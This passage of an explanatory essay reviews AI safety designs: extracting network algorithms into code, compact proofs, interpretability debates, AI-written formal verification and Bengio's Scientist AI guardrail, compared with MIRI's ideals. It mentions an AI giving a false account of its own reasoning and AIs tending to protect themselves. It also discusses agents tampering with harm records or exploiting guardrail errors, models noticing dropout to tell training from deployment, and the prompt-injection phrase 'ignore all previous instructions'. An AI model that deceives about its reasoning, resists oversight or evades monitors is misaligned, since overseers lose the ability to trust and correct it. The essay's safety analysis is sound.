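MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when the team tested it in January 2024, solved 30 from examples, with three attempts per task. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and Michaud and colleagues presented the two methods as complementary. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because language models have improved so much since.

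MIPS could not recover addition in any base from 3 to 7, or a program that reports the largest number so far, which a programmer could write in a line or two. In some cases the network's memory was slightly noisy, so the table contained a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number, the network had stored a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters to find. The team thought MIPS had come close to succeeding on many of these tasks.

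Some of the recovered programs were correct but hard to read. When the task was to add up the last five numbers, MIPS with its simplifying step produced a program that stores those numbers and adds them. Without that step, the program was full of constants such as 190, 480 and 483 that mean nothing to a reader. For the logical AND of two bits, which is `c and d` in Python, MIPS returned a condition with six parts.

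The team also carried out the last step of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, but only for binary addition and only by hand. They translated the program into Dafny, added the annotations that its prover needs, and proved that the program agrees with ordinary addition for every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. The original program has about a dozen lines, and the Dafny file has 113. The proof demonstrates the method but wasn't necessary for this program, because a laptop could have tested all 1,048,576 pairs.

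Michaud and colleagues hoped to extend MIPS to larger networks and to transformers, the type of network behind language models. But the work in one step can grow quickly, because MIPS tries every possible assignment of clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

### Understanding makes a proof shorter

Even if nobody can replace a network with a short program, understanding its algorithm may help prove something about the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a computer has a finite number of states, so a safety property that has no proof must have some way of failing. This is true, but it doesn't limit how long the proof may be. If a system handles a finite number of inputs, any property that holds can be proved by trying them all. A prompt of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about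 10⁴⁷ forms, so trying them all is infeasible for a language model. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs with one argument, which requires knowing why the network treats those inputs alike.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much such knowledge helps in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

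The researchers then analyzed one network in detail. It attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, the single 50 gets about 53% of the attention, so the network narrowly picks 50. The same explanation fitted the other 150 networks.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Each strategy calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the calculation uses the worst case. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

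| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it proves, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network is a sum of a few separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | In addition, attention depends mainly on a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

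The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. It works by showing that the network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which are made from the same numbers and contain at most three different values. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 points lower. Most of the accuracy it still guarantees depends on understanding how the network works. Without using the fact that some quantities in the network hardly vary, a sub-cubic proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%.

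The quality of the explanation also mattered when length stayed the same. The sub-cubic proofs that rely on the simple attention rule tended to guarantee more for those of the 151 networks that followed the rule more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation. If the explanation omits something important about the network, a worst-case assumption has to cover the missing part, which weakens the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose and says they can test explanations reached by any other method. It cites later work on the same approach by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

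This guarantee is broader than the robustness proofs in the verification competition, which cover small changes to particular pictures. It covers all inputs, but only on average, so a network with a proven accuracy of 95% may still be wrong on one input in twenty, and an attacker can choose those inputs. Gross and colleagues' method also allows formally defined scores other than accuracy, so a developer could in principle try to prove a limit on how often a network does something harmful.

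### Errors that nobody can explain

Compact proofs had difficulty giving useful guarantees even for these tiny networks. The attention rule comes from multiplying several weight tables together. Each table is nearly simple, with a small leftover that looks like noise. The leftovers mostly cancel out when the network runs, but a proof can't assume this without a reason. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each table separately and assuming that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The estimated error was then orders of magnitude larger than the true one, which made the guarantee useless.

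For example, if 100 independent errors are each plus or minus 1, their total is typically about 10 in either direction, but in the worst case it is 100. Multiplication makes this gap grow faster, and a large model has many layers of it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates would be reasonable for random inputs, but a proof is most valuable when someone is searching for an input on which the errors don't cancel.

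Code extracted from a large model may also be too long for anyone to read through. A toy network that finds the largest of four numbers can be replaced by one rule, but translating French takes tens of thousands of words, their idioms and many exceptions. No formula generates these, so a program that translated as well as the network would have to store them, and it might be almost as large as the network. It would still be easier to search and edit than weights.

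### Whether large models have readable parts

For years most researchers thought that even the individual pieces of a large model were unreadable. A neuron, one of the units in a network, often responds to things that seem to have nothing in common. In one image model, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate these concepts before they can study the network.

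Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped to discover some of the original examples, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence. In this account, neurons that seem to mix concepts have mostly grown outwards from one concept. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article.

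Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the new estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says that it depends on what counts as "one thing" and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

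Other studies from November support parts of it. Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), colleagues of Cammarata, found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share matter at any moment, and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it concerns the Gospel writer. The prompts that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but its output is the same each time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing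 many neurons, though those neurons generally have something to do with the fact.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will lead to a full explanation. According to the summary of the magazine's article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

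The most direct evidence against a short explanation comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) so that its predictions get only slightly worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim of sparsity. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. If these figures are right, a complete account of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to describe.

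Cammarata and the sceptics are partly discussing different things. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs a description of how a network's parts work together that lets an engineer work out what the network will do on an input nobody has tried. A list of what each neuron does is not enough for that, though a good list would make the description easier to write. Gross and colleagues already had a nearly complete description of their toy networks, and they still could not keep the proof both short and tight.

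Two of the leading laboratories have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks fully. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted to problems it could help with directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully but had found this difficult. The Anthropic team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It wants to investigate why models misbehave and to catch misconduct that doesn't appear in their written reasoning, by looking at activity inside the network.

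That work is useful, and it is more urgent now that models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. But a monitor that spots suspicious activity gives evidence about one run, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a proof about every run. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Writing new code instead

The other route in the 2023 plan, in which a language model writes the code and proofs itself, has advanced much faster. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this with Theorem, a formal methods company. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who are listed first on the compact proofs paper, also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

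*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how the project worked. The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. Software turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The program Rocq (formerly Coq) checks all the proofs.

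During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Unlike the earlier proof about the zlib compression library, the proofs also cover deliberately damaged files. Claude also wrote new code, including a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language, which the team checked with Verus.

A proof that a library never mishandles memory doesn't show that the library does the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about a looser method, in which someone asks a model to formalise a program and look for faults. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts like this. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, call the method excellent for finding bugs but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model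 and specification. The 123 libraries are a better case in one respect, because their specifications came from existing tests and Claude didn't choose them.

An AI can write correct code for a task without understanding how it does the task itself. Claude gives a false account of how it adds 36 and 59, but it can write a correct program for addition, and a proof checker can confirm that the program is correct without examining Claude's weights. This avoids much of Tegmark and Omohundro's worry about an AI having to turn its own know-how into code, at least for tasks where a program can do the job and someone can state what counts as correct.

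Programmers tried for decades to write good code for translation, conversation and recognising pedestrians, and did much worse than networks now do. There is also no formula for a good translation that a prover could work towards. Extracting code from a trained network was attractive because the network already has the ability, so nobody would have to invent the algorithm. But the extracted code would still need a specification before anyone could prove it safe. For now, anyone who wants these abilities has to run the network, and can use verified code only for the software around it.

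## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals of its own

Even when people can't read a large network, they can still choose what to train it for. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a design meant to understand the world without trying to change it. It has two learned parts: a world model that proposes theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that answers questions by weighing those theories. Neither part is supposed to pursue a goal.

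Conjecture wanted to keep its systems within the range of human abilities. Bengio's Scientist AI, by contrast, is allowed to learn as much as its builders can teach it, including how poisons work and how liars think, but it should have no preference about what happens. *Introducing LawZero*, which announced the Montreal nonprofit Bengio set up to build the system, compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

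### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and his co-authors think dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has almost none. Goal-directedness, by their definition, means preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to give accurate odds on whether a photo shows a cat has no such preference, but its makers would give it one if they counted "cat" twice as heavily.

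Intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances all come in degrees, and the paper argues that removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI doesn't limit intelligence, but it aims to eliminate goal-directedness and restricts affordances to stating probabilities. The system should have no real choice even about those probabilities, because the data and starting assumptions determine one correct probability for each question. An ideal system therefore couldn't choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Questions that assume something impossible are an exception. Probability theory doesn't define an answer to them, and the designers want to reject them.

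### Two theories about a painkiller

The system weighs theories using Bayes' rule. Each theory gets a starting weight, its prior, which halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The system multiplies this prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under that theory. The results, rescaled to add up to one, are the theories' posterior weights. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers using these weights.

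Here is an invented case. A hospital wants to know whether a new painkiller is safe for people who already take a common blood-pressure drug. Under the "separate" theory, the drugs don't affect each other and 1% of patients have a bad reaction. Under the "interaction" theory, 20% do. The interaction theory takes two more bits to state, so the priors are 80% and 20%. Then ten patients take both drugs and none has a reaction:

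- Separate: 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.724
- Interaction: 0.2 × 0.80¹⁰ = 0.021

After rescaling, the weights are 97.1% and 2.9%. The estimated risk for the next patient is 0.971 × 1% + 0.029 × 20%, or about 1.5%. The interaction theory is now unlikely, but it still contributes more than a third of that risk.

Ordinary training does not penalize a network for giving the unlikely theory no weight. If two explanations fit the data equally well, a network can put all its confidence in one of them without scoring any worse, and that may be the one in which the action is harmless. Bengio and his co-authors consider this kind of overconfidence a safety hazard in itself.

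Nobody can list every theory about the world, so a large neural network has to approximate the averaging over them. The world model would generate much of the network's training data from its theories, similar to the way a Go program practises on games generated from the rules. The paper predicts that more computing power would bring the network closer to the correct probabilities, so scaling up would make it safer. But even the correct probabilities are only the best that the data allow. The paper concedes that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, and that planning with a learned world model has generally worked less well than planning with a known one.

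### Blocking an agent's actions

A Scientist AI could also supervise an agent that someone else has built. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. People can leave "harm" somewhat vague, because the system would consider several plausible readings of the rule and could block an action that breaks a sufficiently plausible one, even if other readings allow it. This resembles ARIA's gatekeeper, but uses a learned estimate in place of a proof. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and argues that such forecasts should work alongside independent verification and operational controls.

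The same check would apply to the Scientist AI's own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to serious harm, so it returns "noprediction" instead. It compares the risk of answering with the risk of withholding the answer, as Ammann suggested for ARIA's systems.

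An average can still be too optimistic, since the true theory may have little weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain their remedy with a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee acts only when its most worried member accepts the risk, the true risk can't be higher than that member's estimate. The committee can ignore members who are much less credible than the others.

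Their main theorem makes this exact. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep a theory on the list if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every likelier theory. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in \text{list}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action at once, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. The data don't have to be independent draws from an unchanging source.

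In the painkiller example, suppose the hospital wants to be 95% sure, so δ is 0.05. The smaller prior is 20%, so α must be just under 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. The interaction theory then stays on the list until its weight falls below 1%.

| Patients, none with a reaction | Weight of the interaction theory | Average risk | Risk under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 2.5% | 20% |
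| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.35% | 1.1% | 1% |

If the hospital's threshold is 2%, a guardrail that averages would allow the painkiller after eight patients, and the cautious rule would allow it after sixteen. If the interaction theory were true, the chance of sixteen patients in a row having no reaction would be 2.8%, which is within the 5% the hospital accepted.

The paper also gives a simpler rule for independent data, which is to trust the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. With enough data, that theory's estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. In this example, the rule would switch to the separate theory after only eight patients without a reaction, and if the drugs do interact, such a run happens about 17% of the time.

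### What the bound assumes

Both results assume that the true theory is on the original list of candidates with a prior above zero, that the candidates can be numbered one by one, and that someone can calculate the weights. The cautious rule also needs a figure for the true theory's prior, which nobody knows. In the example it was at least 20% because there were only two theories. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is around 1 in 10³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. The list would then include an enormous number of far-fetched theories, some of which would probably predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and his co-authors list excessive caution first among six open problems. Another is that an agent might find and exploit errors in a learned estimator.

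They tested the rules on a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten slot machines. Ten hidden yes-or-no settings determine the average payouts, so there are 1,024 theories. The agent tends to choose machines it expects to pay well, but a payout above a certain level blows up the machine and ends the game. The researchers meant this to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each.

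When α was close to zero, the cautious rule blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and low winnings. When α was close to one, the rule blocked almost nothing and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule did about as well as plain averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. So in the paper's only reported experiment, the cautious rule had no clear advantage over plain averaging, which lacks its guarantee.

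Even a guardrail that knew the true theory failed when it allowed each action a 10% risk of an explosion, because the chance of at least one explosion over 25 such actions is about 93%.

Harm is also hard to measure. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" fit the same data, so evidence can't separate them until an agent tampers with the records. The cautious rule helps because it would usually keep both theories under consideration. If tampering is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

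### Separating what people say from what is true

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in more detail and renames the central network the Predictor. A language model trained to predict people's words also learns to reproduce their boasts, threats and excuses. The Predictor would instead learn from measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs as facts, and from almost everything else as reports that a given source said something on a given date.

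For example, one record might be that the Flat Earth Society stated on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record is true even though the claim is false. The Predictor has to treat "the Earth is accelerating upwards" as a hidden variable, estimate its probability from everything else it has learned, and use it along with other possible causes, such as the society's beliefs, to explain why the society wrote that. When a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the Predictor outputs the probability that the statement is true, such as 0.05, rather than the probability that people would write it.

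LawZero expects this to weaken attacks that hide the words "ignore all previous instructions" in a document, because the Predictor treats them only as a report that somebody wrote those words. LawZero also says that the question needs more study, and the safety argument in the 2026 paper does not cover hostile queries.

The training must also be what the paper calls consequence-invariant, meaning that it scores the Predictor only on how well it matches the fixed data, and never on what happens after someone acts on a prediction. If a forecast turns out wrong, developers can add the outcome to the data for a later version, but they can't choose one version over another because its forecasts led to better results. The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

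The paper illustrates the mathematical version with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, partly influenced by the published prediction. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 5 could predict "right" below 5 and "left" above it. Consequence-invariance rules this out by requiring the Predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards 5 would need an equal pull towards −5. It doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist in the real world, which Bengio and his co-authors leave open.

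### What people can read

A user of the finished system could read its theories, which are statements about what causes what, written in ordinary or mathematical language. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor would give each statement a probability, and those probabilities would determine the final answer. The user could ask for more detail about any step.

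This arrangement is stronger than a chain of thought, which a model can write without using it to reach its answer. If the Explainer's steps don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises that. However, the same network supplies all the probabilities, so a reader can see that it assigns a step a 90% probability but not why.

Nobody could read the network's quick answers either, and the 2025 paper says these will often be the more precise ones. It compares them to the intuitions of a physicist, who knows the equations for flowing water but doesn't use them to pour a glass. The 2026 paper says the network might also hold beliefs it can't put into words. People could therefore inspect the claims but not the process that weighs them.

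### Whether goals could appear anyway

Evolution, which produced minds with goals of their own, selected brains for their effects on the world. Bengio's training method would remove that kind of selection. A network might still develop goals by accident, perhaps because planning is useful for predicting people who plan.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to think a hidden agenda is unlikely to arise. First, a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra instructions, and every ten bits of them make its prior 1,024 times smaller. Second, a network that used some of its limited computing power for plotting would predict less accurately. The first argument applies to the theories, because the system gives shorter ones a higher prior, but not to the weights of the network that averages over them. A network could also mislead people on only a few rare questions and lose very little accuracy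 overall.

The 2026 paper addresses the network directly. It proves that, under its assumptions,

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

A Predictor is "dangerous" here if it would make a chosen harm more likely than a set limit, even with the guardrail in place. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one training score, if developers picked Predictors at random. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

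Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is tiny because a Predictor could cause such harm only if its errors about what is safe were very large, or if many of them fit together. They argue that *C* is small because the training signal contains nothing about consequences. They call this a claim about plausibility, and the theorem assumes that *C* is limited. That assumption is the weak point, because gradient descent routinely finds networks that would almost never turn up by chance, such as ones that can translate French. If predicting people well tends to produce machinery for pursuing goals, training could multiply the share of dangerous networks even if no signal rewards them for being dangerous. Bengio and his co-authors answer that such machinery would either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause a detectable pattern of bad predictions.

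A system with no goals could still affect events through predictions that come true because people believe them. If it publishes a 95% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast correct, though a forecast of 5% might have been correct too. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The 2026 version also allows separate software to choose between self-fulfilling answers by rules written in code. These rules express a preference about outcomes, but people can read and audit them.

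### Turning predictions into actions

Like a CoEm, a Scientist AI could become an agent if someone repeatedly asked it what a person with a certain goal would do next, carried out the answer and fed back the result. The 2025 paper describes this loop and proposes having another copy of the system check each answer for harm. An owner who wants an unguarded agent can switch the check off, and for that case Bengio and his co-authors rely on security around the system, laws and international treaties.

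They also see a use for such loops. They would prefer to build a guarded agent by turning a Scientist AI into one, and they think the world may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a dangerous one. LawZero says its researchers are now working on agentic extensions of the design. The safety argument doesn't cover these extensions, deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

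Customers may prefer agents. Bengio replies that much valuable work, especially in science, doesn't need an agent. A Scientist AI could compare rival theories and suggest the experiment that would best distinguish them, and people would run it. For the painkiller, that might be a test on liver cells, which would settle the question faster than studying more patients. This is a good answer for research but a poor one for people who want software to book their travel or fix their code.

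For those people, Bengio proposes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. According to the 2025 paper, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent could find dangerous actions that the guardrail fails to recognize. A Scientist AI used only as a guardrail would therefore still have to keep up with the leading agents. As a stopgap, the paper proposes training existing language models to explain and estimate risks. Such a guardrail could be ready sooner, but it would be built on models trained to imitate people, which the full design is supposed to avoid.

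### What LawZero has published

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its largest publication so far is the 2026 safety case. Its proofs come with requirements for the system's first stage, which would sort the world's text into facts and reports, but the safety case doesn't include a finished method for the sorting. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, adds a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them, so the trusted part doesn't have to do the creative thinking.

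Its main experimental result concerns ordinary language models. LawZero researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, either by switching some of it off or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples, and did better as the disturbance got stronger.

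Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network at random during training, a technique called dropout. A model that notices dropout might be able to tell training from real use whatever text it is reading, which would make good behaviour in training weaker evidence of how it will behave later. The result supports Bengio's case for changing what training rewards instead of relying on tests, but it doesn't show that his alternative works.

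As a cheaper first test, the 2026 paper suggests training an existing language model further on the sorted records with the new objective, then checking whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely than before. Bengio and his co-authors wouldn't count the result as a true Scientist AI, because they want to train the Predictor from scratch.

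## How much of MIRI's ideal these designs keep

MIRI wanted an AI that people would understand because they had designed it, with only as much ability as one decisive task required. The later designs all have something in common with that ideal, but people can reach similar ideas separately. The written record shows that MIRI influenced the goals of Conjecture and Dalrymple much more than their methods.

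### What the later researchers took from MIRI

In a footnote to its 2023 post, Conjecture credits Chris Olah and Ought with similar ideas, and also, "to a certain degree", the researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, and MIRI. Conjecture's vocabulary is better evidence of MIRI's influence. It wanted to end the "acute risk period", a phrase MIRI had used in 2017. It called humans roughly "corrigible", the word MIRI's circle uses for an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. It also contrasted CoEms with "CEV agents", a term based on Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. Conjecture therefore described the problem in MIRI's terms, but its solution, a chain of small steps with the learned parts marked, looks more like software engineering and Ought's supervision of steps.

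Dalrymple is more explicit about his sources. His 2022 post, written as davidad, again aims to end the acute risk period, and some of its mathematics comes from people MIRI supported. His use of sets of probability distributions draws on infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI research associate Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, though he notes that several mathematicians had found the same idea earlier. He was optimistic that people could write down which outcomes are unacceptable, largely because Andrew Critch and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had made progress on "boundaries", a formal treatment of the line between a living thing and its surroundings. He mentions only "incidentally" that a 2013 result by Christiano, Yudkowsky and two others uses the same kind of set, so it is a similarity rather than a source.

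The architecture came from elsewhere. *Open Agency Architecture*, a page on the LessWrong forum, credits it to Dalrymple and Drexler, among others. Drexler offers *The Open Agency Model* as an alternative to opaque, unitary agents, the kind MIRI mostly worried about. Dalrymple also sees much in common with Stuart Russell's work on provably beneficial AI. He once criticised Russell, arguing that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, but later agreed with him that good enough models are plausible.

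The tools for checking did not come from MIRI. Control engineers had Lyapunov functions about a century before MIRI existed, and Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver dates from the late 1950s. Omohundro also influenced MIRI. He argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, and MIRI has long used the same reasoning to argue for concern about AI.

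MIRI kept most results from its attempt to replace gradient descent private by default, so outsiders could hardly have built on that work. They could draw only on its published arguments, its picture of how events might go well and its more abstract mathematics.

### Four questions for each design

*Principles in AI alignment* is an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which Yudkowsky wrote a great deal. Its principles include understanding the AI, using the least dangerous thinking, and never running a computation that is trying to hurt its builders. Together with the single decisive task in MIRI's 2017 text, these principles are a fair test of how much of MIRI's ideal the designs keep.

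| Design | Do people understand the part that does the hard thinking? | Where does the limit come from? | Does it have only the ability the task needs? | One decisive task or general use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ideal | Yes, because they designed it | The design: the AI doesn't look for solutions nobody wants | Yes | One decisive task |
| Cognitive emulation | They understand the plan, but not what happens inside each model call | Partly the design, partly rules for users | No, the cap is the human range, whatever the task | General use, first of all for research |
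| Guaranteed safe AI | No, they understand the world model, the specification and the checker | Mostly a barrier that rejects bad proposals | The installed controller may, but the AI that produced it doesn't | Many narrow uses, though the 2022 plan had one decisive aim |
| Learned algorithms turned into code | Yes, where the extraction works, which so far means toy tasks | The design: the program can do only its job | Yes, once the operator discards the network | Many separate tasks |
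| Scientist AI | They can read its claims, but not how it weighs them | The design (no goals), plus a guardrail | No, it should learn as much as possible | General questions, and checking other AIs |

No row in the table matches MIRI's in every column. Extracted code comes closest, but it has achieved the least on important tasks.

### Understanding the part that thinks

LessWrong's *Understandability principle*, last edited by MIRI's Rob Bensinger in 2017, holds that people are more likely to align an AI the more they understand about what is going on inside it. According to the page, almost nobody disagrees with this in its broadest form. The designs differ in which part people have to understand.

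Conjecture's answer has become less convincing. People can follow the plan that connects the model calls, but one call can now contain as much unwritten reasoning as a long chain of calls once did, so more of the hard reasoning happens where people can't read it.

Dalrymple doesn't think people need to understand the planner. He accepts that a useful network will always contain more than anyone understands. For the model of the world, he would discard whatever people can't understand and keep the rest. He doesn't expect this to work for a planner, because the best way to act in even a very simple world, such as a Go board, can be far beyond human understanding. So he would have people read the model of the world and a model checker examine the planner. The checker covers the whole network, not just the parts that a researcher with interpretability tools can read.

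Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that AI can extract, which would make superintelligence easier to control. He reported that AI's success rate at verifying programs automatically had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, and said his team was working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. This is good progress in writing and checking programs, but it is weak evidence for the conjecture, because a network that writes a correct messaging app hasn't turned its own ability to write, translate or persuade into code. The study of 23 open models found that the number of neurons needed to account for one prediction grows with the size of the model, which suggests the opposite of what Tegmark conjectured.

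### The least ability, for one task

Yudkowsky's rule in LessWrong's *Minimality principle* was to choose the act that needs the least dangerous thinking. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he expected about 98% of a workable alignment solution to be not thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't need. The other 2% would be thinking about one dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone.

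Scientist AI is nearly the reverse of this. Bengio wants it to learn about poisons and liars, and relies on it having no preference about what anyone does with the knowledge. Ngo suggested something similar in 2021, that a system trained mainly to predict might understand the world better than people do while lacking much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that every output affects the world, whatever its makers call it, and that people who expect understanding without agency don't see how much the two have in common.

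He illustrated this with cars. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well and count on it being unable to drive blue ones, because almost everything it learns about red cars applies to blue ones. Developers could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but that is a different and less reliable kind of limit. The argument is a problem for any design whose limits depend on what its builders left out of the training. Extracted code avoids this problem, because a program that adds numbers contains nothing else.

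Ngo asked about an AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky said that if such a system could do something decisive, it would immediately become the obvious line of research, although he wouldn't know how to build it safely. He could imagine a fairly shallow system settling one hard conjecture by combining many memorised patterns with a deep search, but he couldn't see how one more machine-readable proof would save the world. Proof has since become much more useful for safety than that, because so much important software can be verified. But although the checked code is narrow, the proofs about the 123 open-source libraries came from Claude, a general-purpose model with far more ability than the job required.

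Conjecture kept MIRI's aim but hoped to use CoEms to speed up alignment research, a use that Yudkowsky had already rejected. Ngo had proposed much the same decisive task in 2021, and Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought both were more dangerous than engineering tiny machines, the field he preferred for such an AI.

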